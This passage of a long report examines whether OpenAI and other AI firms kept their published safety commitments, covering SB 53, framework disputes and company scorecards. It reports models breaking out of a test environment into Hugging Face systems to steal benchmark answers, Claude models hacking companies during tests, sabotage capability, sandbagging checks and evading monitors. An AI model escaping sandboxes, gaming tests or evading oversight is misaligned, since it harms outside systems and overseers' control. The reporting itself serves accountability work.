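| Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 without OpenAI's safety review | Complaints by earlier witnesses, which Musk's lawyer put to an expert | Alleged |
| OpenAI dissolved Campbell's safety team | Campbell's own experience, under oath | Sworn first-hand evidence; no finding by the jury |
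| Board members doubted Altman's honesty | McCauley's own account, under oath | Good evidence of the doubts, but not that they were justified |
| Musk sued too late | Jury verdict, which the judge accepted | Decided |

Both sides stood to gain a lot from their version of events. Musk owns xAI, a competitor, and OpenAI argued that he was suing to slow it down. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, while Musk's lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI leaders to attack Altman's credibility. McCauley was hardly neutral either, since she had voted to remove Altman and resigned when he returned, but she was in a position to know what the board was told.

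On 18 May the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours of deliberation because he had missed the three-year deadline for filing them. It did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune (2026), and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI reviewed GPT-4 Turbo properly, and neither do Molo's questions. The dated review, if OpenAI carried one out, would be better evidence than what either side's lawyers said about it.

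## Comparing a release with the company's own rules

When a company has published a safety framework, outsiders can start checking a release without an inside witness by comparing the framework with the system card and looking for duties the company seems to have skipped. Critics of OpenAI did this in February, July and September 2026. Each dispute was over a few words, and the facts that would have settled it were inside the company.

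### What SB 53 requires

Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked little more than its reputation. That changed in January, when California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect. The law requires major developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, and bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). An incident counts as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

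California's law also requires a developer to publish a report before deploying a model, summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the part outside evaluators played. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to the website TensorFeed. That is a small sum for a company that trains frontier models, so a public finding that it had broken the law would probably hurt it more than the fine.

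Companies still write their own rules. Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, the watchdog group that made the February and September complaints. He told Nolan that SB 53 requires very little of companies, since they can adopt any plan they like and change it as needed, as long as they don't violate it or lie about it.

A framework with few firm duties is easy to comply with. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that OpenAI's framework imposes no firm duties. The procedure for approving a release supports their argument. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. He can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence internally, although the board can reverse him. If he released a model against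 the group's advice, OpenAI could still say that it had followed its procedure.

An outsider also has to know which document is legally binding. In February, the Midas Project treated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as the binding one. In May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states that it is the company's framework under California law. The table compares the two documents.

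| | Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy on the most serious risks | Meeting legal duties in California and the European Union |
| Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
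| Risks with levels | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Consequence of the top cyber level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | No automatic halt; no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |

OpenAI copied its two descriptions of a Critical cyber model into Tier 3 of the new framework almost word for word, but left out the order to halt. So since May, OpenAI has perhaps been able to ignore its strictest rule without breaking SB 53, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone about doing so. A lawyer might argue otherwise, because OpenAI also wrote that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices".

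### February: safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports no definitive evidence that the model had reached High. But the model had passed the marks OpenAI set on all three of its hacking tests, so the company could not rule it out. It accepted the High safeguards as a precaution, and neither side disputes the High classification.

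The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped one of those safeguards, the protection against *misalignment*. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. OpenAI replied that a High cyber model needs this protection only if it also has *long-range autonomy*, which the company defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a person directing it. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

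Four passages in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bear on the question.

| Passage | Decisive words | Which side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a High cyber model | Protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | The critics, because it has no condition about autonomy |
| Description of the risk, in the column beside it | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | OpenAI |
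| Planned response to long-range autonomy | For a model at High in any area, "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" | Mostly the critics, though the column heading is "Potential response" |
| Appendix on misaligned models | "Lack of Autonomous Capability" | The critics |

The appendix is the critics' best evidence, although it gets less attention than the other passages. In it, OpenAI lists claims it could make to show that it has dealt with the danger of a misaligned model. One is that the model cannot act on its own for long, which OpenAI would support with tests of long-range autonomy. So a lack of autonomy is a way of meeting the requirement. If it removed the requirement altogether, OpenAI would have had little reason to list it.

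OpenAI could therefore have written a safeguards report arguing mainly that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. This argument would have needed good tests to support it, but OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests and no set threshold, and it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. OpenAI was also monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it wrote that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment (use of the model inside the company).

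The other evidence on autonomy in the card is mixed. CAISI, the US government's testing body, found the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI thought the hacking tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But when the security company Irregular gave the model multi-stage attacks to plan and carry out, it completed none of them. Apollo Research found that the model was better at sabotage than its predecessors when told to attempt it, scoring 0.88 out of 1 against 0.75 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's argument about autonomy rested mainly on what the model was unable to do, and Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments of that kind.

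An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process. The spokesperson said that the substitute tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked such autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of how long a task a model can complete alone.

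OpenAI also said in the card that it had "recently realized" its framework's wording was ambiguous and would clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. One outside reading was made before anyone had a stake in the answer. In April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the requirements triggered by a model rated High for cybersecurity, but qualified this with "probably".

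The critics have the better reading. OpenAI's is possible, but it moves a condition from the description of a risk into the list of duties. OpenAI also announced this reading in the system card for the release it was defending, so nobody outside the company could have known about it beforehand. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release, which seems right on either reading.

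The disputed safeguard is for large-scale *internal* deployment. On the critics' reading, OpenAI would therefore have needed it from the time its own staff began using the model widely, which may not have been 5 February, when the model launched to customers. OpenAI monitored all internal use of Codex through its standard tools, which suggests that many employees used it, but the company didn't say how many. To settle the dispute, an investigator would need that number, the scores on the substitute tests, the cut-offs OpenAI applied to them, and any misalignment report the Safety Advisory Group saw.

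The critics had a weaker case about *misuse* than about misalignment, even though testers had broken through some of the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's red-teamers spent 1,375 hours attacking the system that blocks dangerous hacking requests and found six universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the red-teamers' jailbreaks were not a reason to delay the launch, because other safeguards stood behind the blocking system and OpenAI would repair the gaps. That may have been a sound decision. Even if it wasn't, the critics had no rule to cite against it, because the framework only requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For misalignment, the framework calls for a particular kind of safeguard, and OpenAI didn't claim to have a complete one.

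### July: did an internal model reach Critical?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released, had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a hacking test. Several experts then asked whether the unreleased model had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Nolan (2026) reported their views in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*

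A model is Critical if it fits either of the threshold's two descriptions, the one about unknown flaws or the one about a new kind of attack. The next table compares the threshold's wording with the accounts of the incident from Nolan and OpenAI's later technical report.

| Words in the threshold | What happened | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| **Unknown flaws:** "without human intervention" | The models found and exploited unknown flaws with nobody guiding them | Yes |
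| "of all severity levels" | Johnston doubted that the flaws were of the most serious kind | Unclear |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | The models got into systems at Hugging Face and a few other places | Doubtful |
| **New attack:** "end-to-end novel strategies" | The models planned and completed the attack themselves, partly with login details that had already leaked | Arguable |
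| "hardened targets" | OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents can attack "hardened production environments" | Yes, in OpenAI's own words |
| "only a high level desired goal" | The models had a test to pass, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face | Probably |

Johnston thought "a plain reading" put the model at Critical, but he pointed out a difficulty with the phrase "all severity levels". OpenAI might say that the phrase includes flaws that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system, and that the models had not shown they could find those. This objection applies only to the description about unknown flaws. The description of a new attack doesn't mention severity, so the critics have a better case there.

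OpenAI could also reply that the threshold describes what one model can do, but in July many copies of two models shared their discoveries. That reply would be fairly weak, because OpenAI's technical report attributes the main break-in at Hugging Face to a single agent running the unreleased model.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan when she asked whether the models met the Critical standard. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish what it learned. OpenAI's later statements imply that it had not designated the unreleased model as Critical. On 7 August it wrote that Astra had played no part in the incident, and on 1 September it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had told Nolan that if the July attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the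 threshold works, and these dates and designations do not explain that.

#### What a halt would have meant

OpenAI ended all training and use of the unreleased model, and of models derived from it, on 25 July, five days after finding evidence that its agents might have been involved. This was roughly what the Critical rule would have required for that model, though OpenAI did not concede that the rule applied.

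The designation still matters because a halt must last until OpenAI has specified "a Critical standard", and the framework doesn't contain one. The examples in its appendix are all for High models. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. But on 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying it could not rule out Critical for Astra, OpenAI still described the update as future work in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

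Some training and testing of Astra continued in the meantime, under stricter security rules. OpenAI can argue that those rules were the Critical standard, since it never promised to put the standard in the framework, and "specified" only means written down. On 1 September it also set out two aims for a model at this level: to stop attackers from using it against critical systems, and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These aims are sensible, but neither is a measurable level of protection. An outsider would need a dated copy of the standard to know whether OpenAI had it before the work continued.

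OpenAI was also less cautious with one level than the other. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High from the start because it could not rule that level out in February. When it could not rule out Critical for Astra in August, it paused only the work that fell short of its new security rules. This is defensible if those rules were good enough for a Critical model, but otherwise OpenAI should have halted all work on Astra until it had better ones.

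#### The February clause again

The July incident also revived the argument about misalignment safeguards. OpenAI had said in February that the safeguards become necessary when High cyber ability is combined with long-range autonomy. Johnston told Nolan that the model that hacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy", and asked where the safeguards were. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could repeat its earlier defence.

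The framework lists monitoring among its safeguards for this purpose. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, nobody was monitoring the unreleased model's reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI wrote in August that it had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest and had not applied this monitoring to every training or test run in which a model could use tools.

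OpenAI could still argue that the safeguard didn't apply, because it covers "large-scale" internal deployment and, according to the technical report, only a small number of staff used the unreleased model for research. But the framework doesn't define "large-scale", and the number of staff is a poor measure of it because a few researchers can run a great many agents at once. The missing safeguard would also have helped, since OpenAI concluded that its present monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

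GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the incident, is harder to exempt because OpenAI had rated it High and it was a commercial product. If OpenAI's staff used it widely, the only question left under the company's own reading of its rules is whether the model had long-range autonomy. Nobody outside the company can answer that without OpenAI's test results.

### September: Astra's missing risk tiers

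The September complaint was about the newer document, which OpenAI had written to satisfy SB 53. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not assigned risk tiers to any of its major releases since May. Those releases were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards mentioned the tiers. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year.

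According to Forlini, OpenAI had committed to giving each new model a tier in four categories (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control), but OpenAI's wording is looser. OpenAI says it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". It set no tiers for manipulation, saying that it was still working out how to assess that risk and that monitoring after release might address it better than testing beforehand. It called its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", except those for AI self-improvement.

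OpenAI also did not promise to publish a tier. It wrote that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, records the results of its assessments in a report on each model, and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere.

The Midas Project can point to firmer language in the same document. OpenAI wrote that it *currently* estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, without the qualifier "where appropriate". It also wrote that covered models go through tests before deployment that are designed to show whether their risks have reached a new tier. If both statements are true, OpenAI should have had such an estimate for Astra before 3 September.

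OpenAI told Forlini it was confident that it complied with SB 53, and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. OpenAI had described the two documents in much the same way when it published the newer one in May, so this explanation was not new in September.

For cybersecurity and biology, the levels in the two documents match so closely that a reader can translate High as Tier 2 and Critical as Tier 3. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so a reader can infer that it is Tier 3 there, and omitting the tier makes little practical difference.

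Loss of control has no matching level in the Preparedness Framework. That framework covers AI self-improvement, which is only part of the subject, and treats long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as topics for research. The newer framework places a model in Tier 2 for loss of control if it does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even by people or programs that read its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably show whether it is evading control.

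It would be useful to know where OpenAI places Astra on that scale, since the company found the model's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra's system card contains a lot of evidence about the model's behaviour, so it would be unfair to say that OpenAI ignored the danger. But without a tier, readers have to guess how much danger OpenAI thought the evidence showed.

The complaint is therefore weak if it means that OpenAI had to publish a tier for every category. It is stronger if it means that OpenAI had to assess loss of control and summarise the result before each release, as SB 53 requires for catastrophic risks. If the Safety Advisory Group assigned tiers to the three models internally, OpenAI could settle most of the argument by publishing them. If it didn't, OpenAI had published a method for regulators that it was not using to make decisions.

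### Who could get the documents

The records needed to settle these disputes probably exist. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to document the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations. Outsiders have no such right, but a government investigator may be able to demand the original records.

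The reporting on these disputes gives no sign that California's attorney general has fined or sued OpenAI under SB 53. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Its silence since then doesn't clear OpenAI, because the office would probably stay silent during an investigation too.

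The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has been slightly more open. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed an investigation into the dangers that AI products, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, pose to consumers. A week later, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) wrote in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that the FTC had opened the investigation in the summer, and that officials said it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. He added that the agency had not said which products or period it was examining.

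It also had not confirmed that it was investigating the companies' safety promises. Brinsa argues that such promises could become evidence because federal law prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

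These tests would fit some release promises better than others. A business that bought an AI agent because the seller said it ran in an isolated, monitored environment could say the claim had misled it. Hardly anyone chooses a ChatGPT subscription because of a safety framework's clause about internal deployment, so the February dispute would make a poor deception case even if the Midas Project is right about the wording. SB 53 suits that dispute better, because the attorney general would have to show only that OpenAI had broken a rule it adopted, not that a customer had been misled.

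The FTC's most useful power here may be its ability to compel answers. The New York Post reported that the agency was drafting civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas and can force a company to hand over documents and make its executives testify. The FTC also planned to ask METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face incident, for information. As of 7 October, Brinsa had seen no report that the agency had sent the demands.

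## Studies that score companies on their commitments

Complaints like those against OpenAI deal with one release and one clause at a time. Other researchers have listed many promises or good practices, checked each company against the list and published a score. Scores make companies easy to compare, and newspapers like to report them. They are also easy to misread, because a company that scores 53% has not necessarily kept 53% of its promises. The score's meaning depends on what the researchers counted and what they did when a company had published nothing.

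### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues used the most transparent method. Each of their 30 indicators includes a quotation from the White House text, and scoring the 16 signatories took 480 decisions. Two members of the team scored everything independently, recording a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 decisions (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The team accepted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, which excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. Because the team released a justification for every score, anyone who disagrees with a score can change it and recalculate.

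OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did poorly on the commitments that matter most for a release. The average score for red-teaming was 35%. Eight companies showed that they used outside red-teamers and seven showed that their internal red-teaming was adequate, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they covered every risk on the White House's list. Five companies had published the safety evaluations the commitments call for, and five had published adversarial testing results.

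The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where the average score is 17% in the abstract but 23% in the table of results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company that, as far as the researchers knew, builds no frontier models. They gave it full marks by default, which produces the 23% figure. Counting it as zero gives 17%, and leaving it out gives 18%. The overall average is 52% in the abstract, but the company totals add up to 53.3% (256 points out of 480).

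These differences are small, but the rule behind them affects some companies more. A company got the point for any indicator that didn't apply to it. Palantir earned 14 points, or 47%, but seven were for indicators about things it doesn't make, such as models that generate images or sound. On the 23 indicators that did apply, it scored 30%. The rule also helps explain why watermarking had the highest average score of any commitment, at 92%.

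### What to do with silence

Wang and colleagues did the opposite, giving a company a zero if they found no evidence that it had done something, just as they did when the evidence was too thin.

A hypothetical case shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a company has made ten promises, and outsiders find good evidence that it kept five and broke two, but no evidence either way about the other three.

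| Treatment of the three unknowns | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 5 out of 10 | 50% |
| Leave them out | 5 out of 7 | 71% |
| Count them as kept | 8 out of 10 | 80% |

The true figure lies between 50% and 80%. A score of 71% assumes that the company kept the promises outsiders can't check about as often as the ones they can. That is doubtful, because companies usually advertise their good deeds, and one that says nothing about a promise may well have nothing to report. This argument is stronger for some promises than for others. If a company promised to publish its test results and published none, it broke that promise and a zero is correct, but a company that promised to guard its model weights has good reason not to describe its security measures even if it has them in place.

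Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have met the others in private. A zero in their scoring could mean either that a company broke a commitment or that it published no evidence of keeping it, so readers can't work out a range like the one in the example.

A point doesn't prove that a company kept a promise either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers knew about this conflict, but their rule was to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. The scores are therefore best read as the share of commitments for which a company has published acceptable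 evidence.

Scoring companies is still useful, partly because it reveals when they claim too much. Meta said it had met its commitment to share safety information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models. The researchers did not accept this, because they counted only information that was not public. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders who report security flaws, but got no point because it had not said whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

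### Scoring the text of safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 safety frameworks available in October 2025 on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores measure how strong the companies' rules are, not whether the companies follow them. The researchers work with SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk.

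In their ideal framework, a company first decides how much risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses measurable signs that a model is becoming dangerous enough to exceed that limit. For each sign, it sets a level of performance that its safeguards must reach, with a margin for error. For instance, a company might accept at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a thousand deaths. It would then work out what score on a biology test suggests a model could exceed that limit, and what share of dangerous requests its filters must block once a model reaches that score. An outsider could compare a release with these numbers, but not with OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

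No company came close to the ideal. The scores ran from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first and OpenAI second, with 33%. No framework gave a number for the greatest risk the company would impose on society, and most had no clear, binding commitment to halt development if safeguards proved inadequate. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%. (Versions of the study differ slightly, with 34% or 35% for Anthropic and between 51% and 54% for the combined framework.)

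The combined figure is the most useful of these numbers. A company can hardly call a practice impossible when a competitor has already adopted it, so the gap between 18% and 52% is mostly a matter of willingness. The remaining gap is harder to blame on anyone, because AI developers have no data on AI-assisted biological attacks comparable to the decades of accident data that nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of a failure. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores are to be expected in such a young field.

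They also found that several leading companies had weakened clear commitments by adding words such as "may" or "as appropriate", and that more companies had made their safeguards depend on competitors. Readers can check these findings more easily than the scores because they need only the old and new texts.

These scores rate the text of a company's framework, so a company gets the same score whether it follows the framework or ignores it. Scores also go out of date when the text changes. Anthropic earned its 35% with a policy that still contained the promise to pause, and it replaced that policy four months later.

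### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the broadest scope of these studies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas and sent it to seven outside experts. They gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged the grades. It also sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered.

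| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Average (A+ is 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
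| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

(The report's running text gives OpenAI a C+. The C in its table must be right, because a C+ starts at 2.3.)

Four companies' grades fell between the two editions and one rose. Changes to the index may explain some of this. The institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use of AI, and a new reviewer joined the panel. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, so a slightly different panel could have left its grade unchanged.

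The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" promises to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. They thought Anthropic's retreat had damaged safety frameworks throughout the industry. They also judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks.

The evidence is thinner for OpenAI. The reviewer who discussed its framework objected to the clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if competitors have weaker ones. That clause weakens the framework but does not void it, because the text still required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level.

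The overall grades hardly reflect these changes. Anthropic had a C+ both before and after it gave up its promise to pause, which was the most important change to a release promise in the period. It may have improved in other areas, or its average may have dropped too little to lower its grade.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories' promise to produce safety frameworks by the next summit was simple enough to check without an elaborate scoring system. The summit began in Paris on 10 February 2025, and nine days later the Midas Project (2025) graded all 16 original signatories. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

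The ten are a mixed group, because a company could fail by publishing nothing or by publishing an incomplete framework. Meta, for example, published a framework that month. Deciding whether a framework's thresholds are too vague takes judgement, unlike checking whether the framework exists, and the Midas Project found vague thresholds even at OpenAI and Microsoft.

Progress since then has been partial. Four more companies joined the commitments, bringing the total to 20. METR's list had 12 frameworks in December 2025, so even if signatories wrote all of them, at least eight had published none. xAI now has a framework, but Mistral and Z.ai still had none when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. Both had promised at Seoul to publish one by the deadline (Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu), so these are among the clearest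 breaches in this literature.

### Why release timing hardly appears

None of these studies measures whether a company released a model when it said it would, or after meeting the conditions it had set. One reason is that the White House text contained no release date or waiting period for Wang and colleagues to score. Comparing companies also requires asking the same questions about each one, but promises about release, such as Anthropic's plan to try out safeguards on an Opus model before a Mythos-class one, tend to concern a single model. And the facts needed to check these promises, such as the day the outside testers finished, are often private.

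In these studies, the index's indicator on outside testing before release comes closest to checking whether companies release models as cautiously as they say. It covers whether independent experts had meaningful access to a model, and the institute's questionnaire includes six questions on the subject. The indicator covers whether testing took place, but a company could score well on it and still launch before acting on the results.

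Scoring studies also cover evidence only up to a fixed date, while companies release models every month or two. The index's cutoff was six days before Anthropic released Fable 5 and three months before OpenAI released Astra. Its grades therefore reflect neither release, although its introduction mentions the suspension of Fable 5.

Researchers could add at least one timing measure, the lag between a model's launch and its safety report, without inside information. If an indicator records only whether a report exists, Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro gets the same score as one published on launch day.

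### Where the studies agree and clash

All four assessments put Anthropic at or near the top, and those that cover OpenAI's general practice rank it close behind or slightly ahead. They also found a wide gap between the best and worst companies. The three that examined safety frameworks found their thresholds too vague, and both of the more recent ones found companies loosening earlier commitments.

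This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the studies are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute's own panel graded the safety frameworks, but it used SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence. If SaferAI overlooked something or overemphasized it, the institute's index could easily repeat the mistake.

The studies appear to disagree most about OpenAI, which scored 83% with Wang and colleagues and 33% with Stelling and colleagues. Both scores can be right because the studies used different standards. Wang and colleagues used the White House commitments, which ask for fairly modest things, and OpenAI had published evidence of doing most of them. Stelling and colleagues compared OpenAI's framework with the standards of industries that have spent decades learning to prevent disasters. Quoting only one of the scores would mislead readers, even if the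 score is accurate.

Missing information is a problem for the index too, and the institute admits that it often can't tell poor safety practice from poor disclosure. When its reviewers considered how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. The institute had no rule for such cases, so each reviewer had to decide how to treat them. It also set no weights for the indicators within an area and keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether a C came from seven reviewers who agreed or from a mix of Bs and Ds. It did publish the evidence the panel received, so readers willing to work through it can form their own opinion.

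### Who does the scoring

The organisations behind the scores have their own views. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* includes, in a list of the institute's news, a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation launched in early 2026. Low grades for voluntary safety support the case for such laws. Some of the index's indicators also reflect the institute's priorities. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and another records whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire.

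The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but Axios noted that several of them, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, are well known for their concern about advanced AI. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel criticised OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project also has a double role, grading companies and filing complaints against them. Wang and colleagues have less obvious interests at stake, and their paper lists a Stanford fellowship as its only source of funding.

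A panel of worried experts will probably grade every company harshly, which makes the ranking more reliable than the grades unless the panel's views also favour a certain kind of company. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, because those companies' customers decide which safety controls to add. This is a reasonable objection to some of the indicators on safeguards. But publishing weights doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework, since it promised to publish one and other companies that publish weights, such as Meta, have written theirs.

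Russell's summary goes further than the evidence. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, he said that companies had abandoned commitments to release models only with suitable safety measures and now planned to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The index documents weaker promises to pause, but not a plan to release models that a company knows to be unsafe. OpenAI's framework still required safeguards before releasing a High model. Less than three months later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety tests.

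## Internal use and unannounced model changes

A model's release date is when people outside the company get access to it, but the company's own staff usually start using it earlier. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes, based on the system card, that Anthropic employees had access to an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April.

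Anthropic rewrote its rules that same day, dropping its promise to pause. The gap between the rewrite and the next model is therefore 42 days if measured to the launch, but zero if measured to first internal use. This doesn't show that Anthropic rewrote its rules for this model.

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally during the six months it spent testing the model. That period has probably been shorter for more recent models, though outsiders often don't know how long it lasted.

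AI company staff can make heavy use of models internally. Anthropic disclosed that its staff became about four times as productive, on average, with Mythos Preview, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). A model used inside the company may also be able to reach its code, training systems and model weights, which no customer's model can. Some staff use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. Before letting employees use Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a 24-hour review that included checking whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. That review was shorter than the three working days the UK AI Security Institute had with Opus 4.6, although Anthropic could keep testing Mythos Preview while its staff used it.

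### Missing safeguards

At a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026, Alan Chan of GovAI said that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Chan considered running models with "cyber safeguards off" a potential factor in recent incidents, though Chan did not name any of the incidents.

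The companies had already confirmed part of this. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests run without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions.

Both admissions are about tests, so they don't show how well the companies protect everyday internal work. A company has a good reason to switch off refusals in a hacking test, since testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. But that reason doesn't apply to switching off monitoring, which can run in the background without changing the model's answers.

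Based on the incidents, Chan also thought that the safety tests companies publish before a release may not represent the conditions in which they have used the model. A system card can accurately describe the version customers receive but contain little information about the version employees had been using for weeks.

### The employees' warning in November

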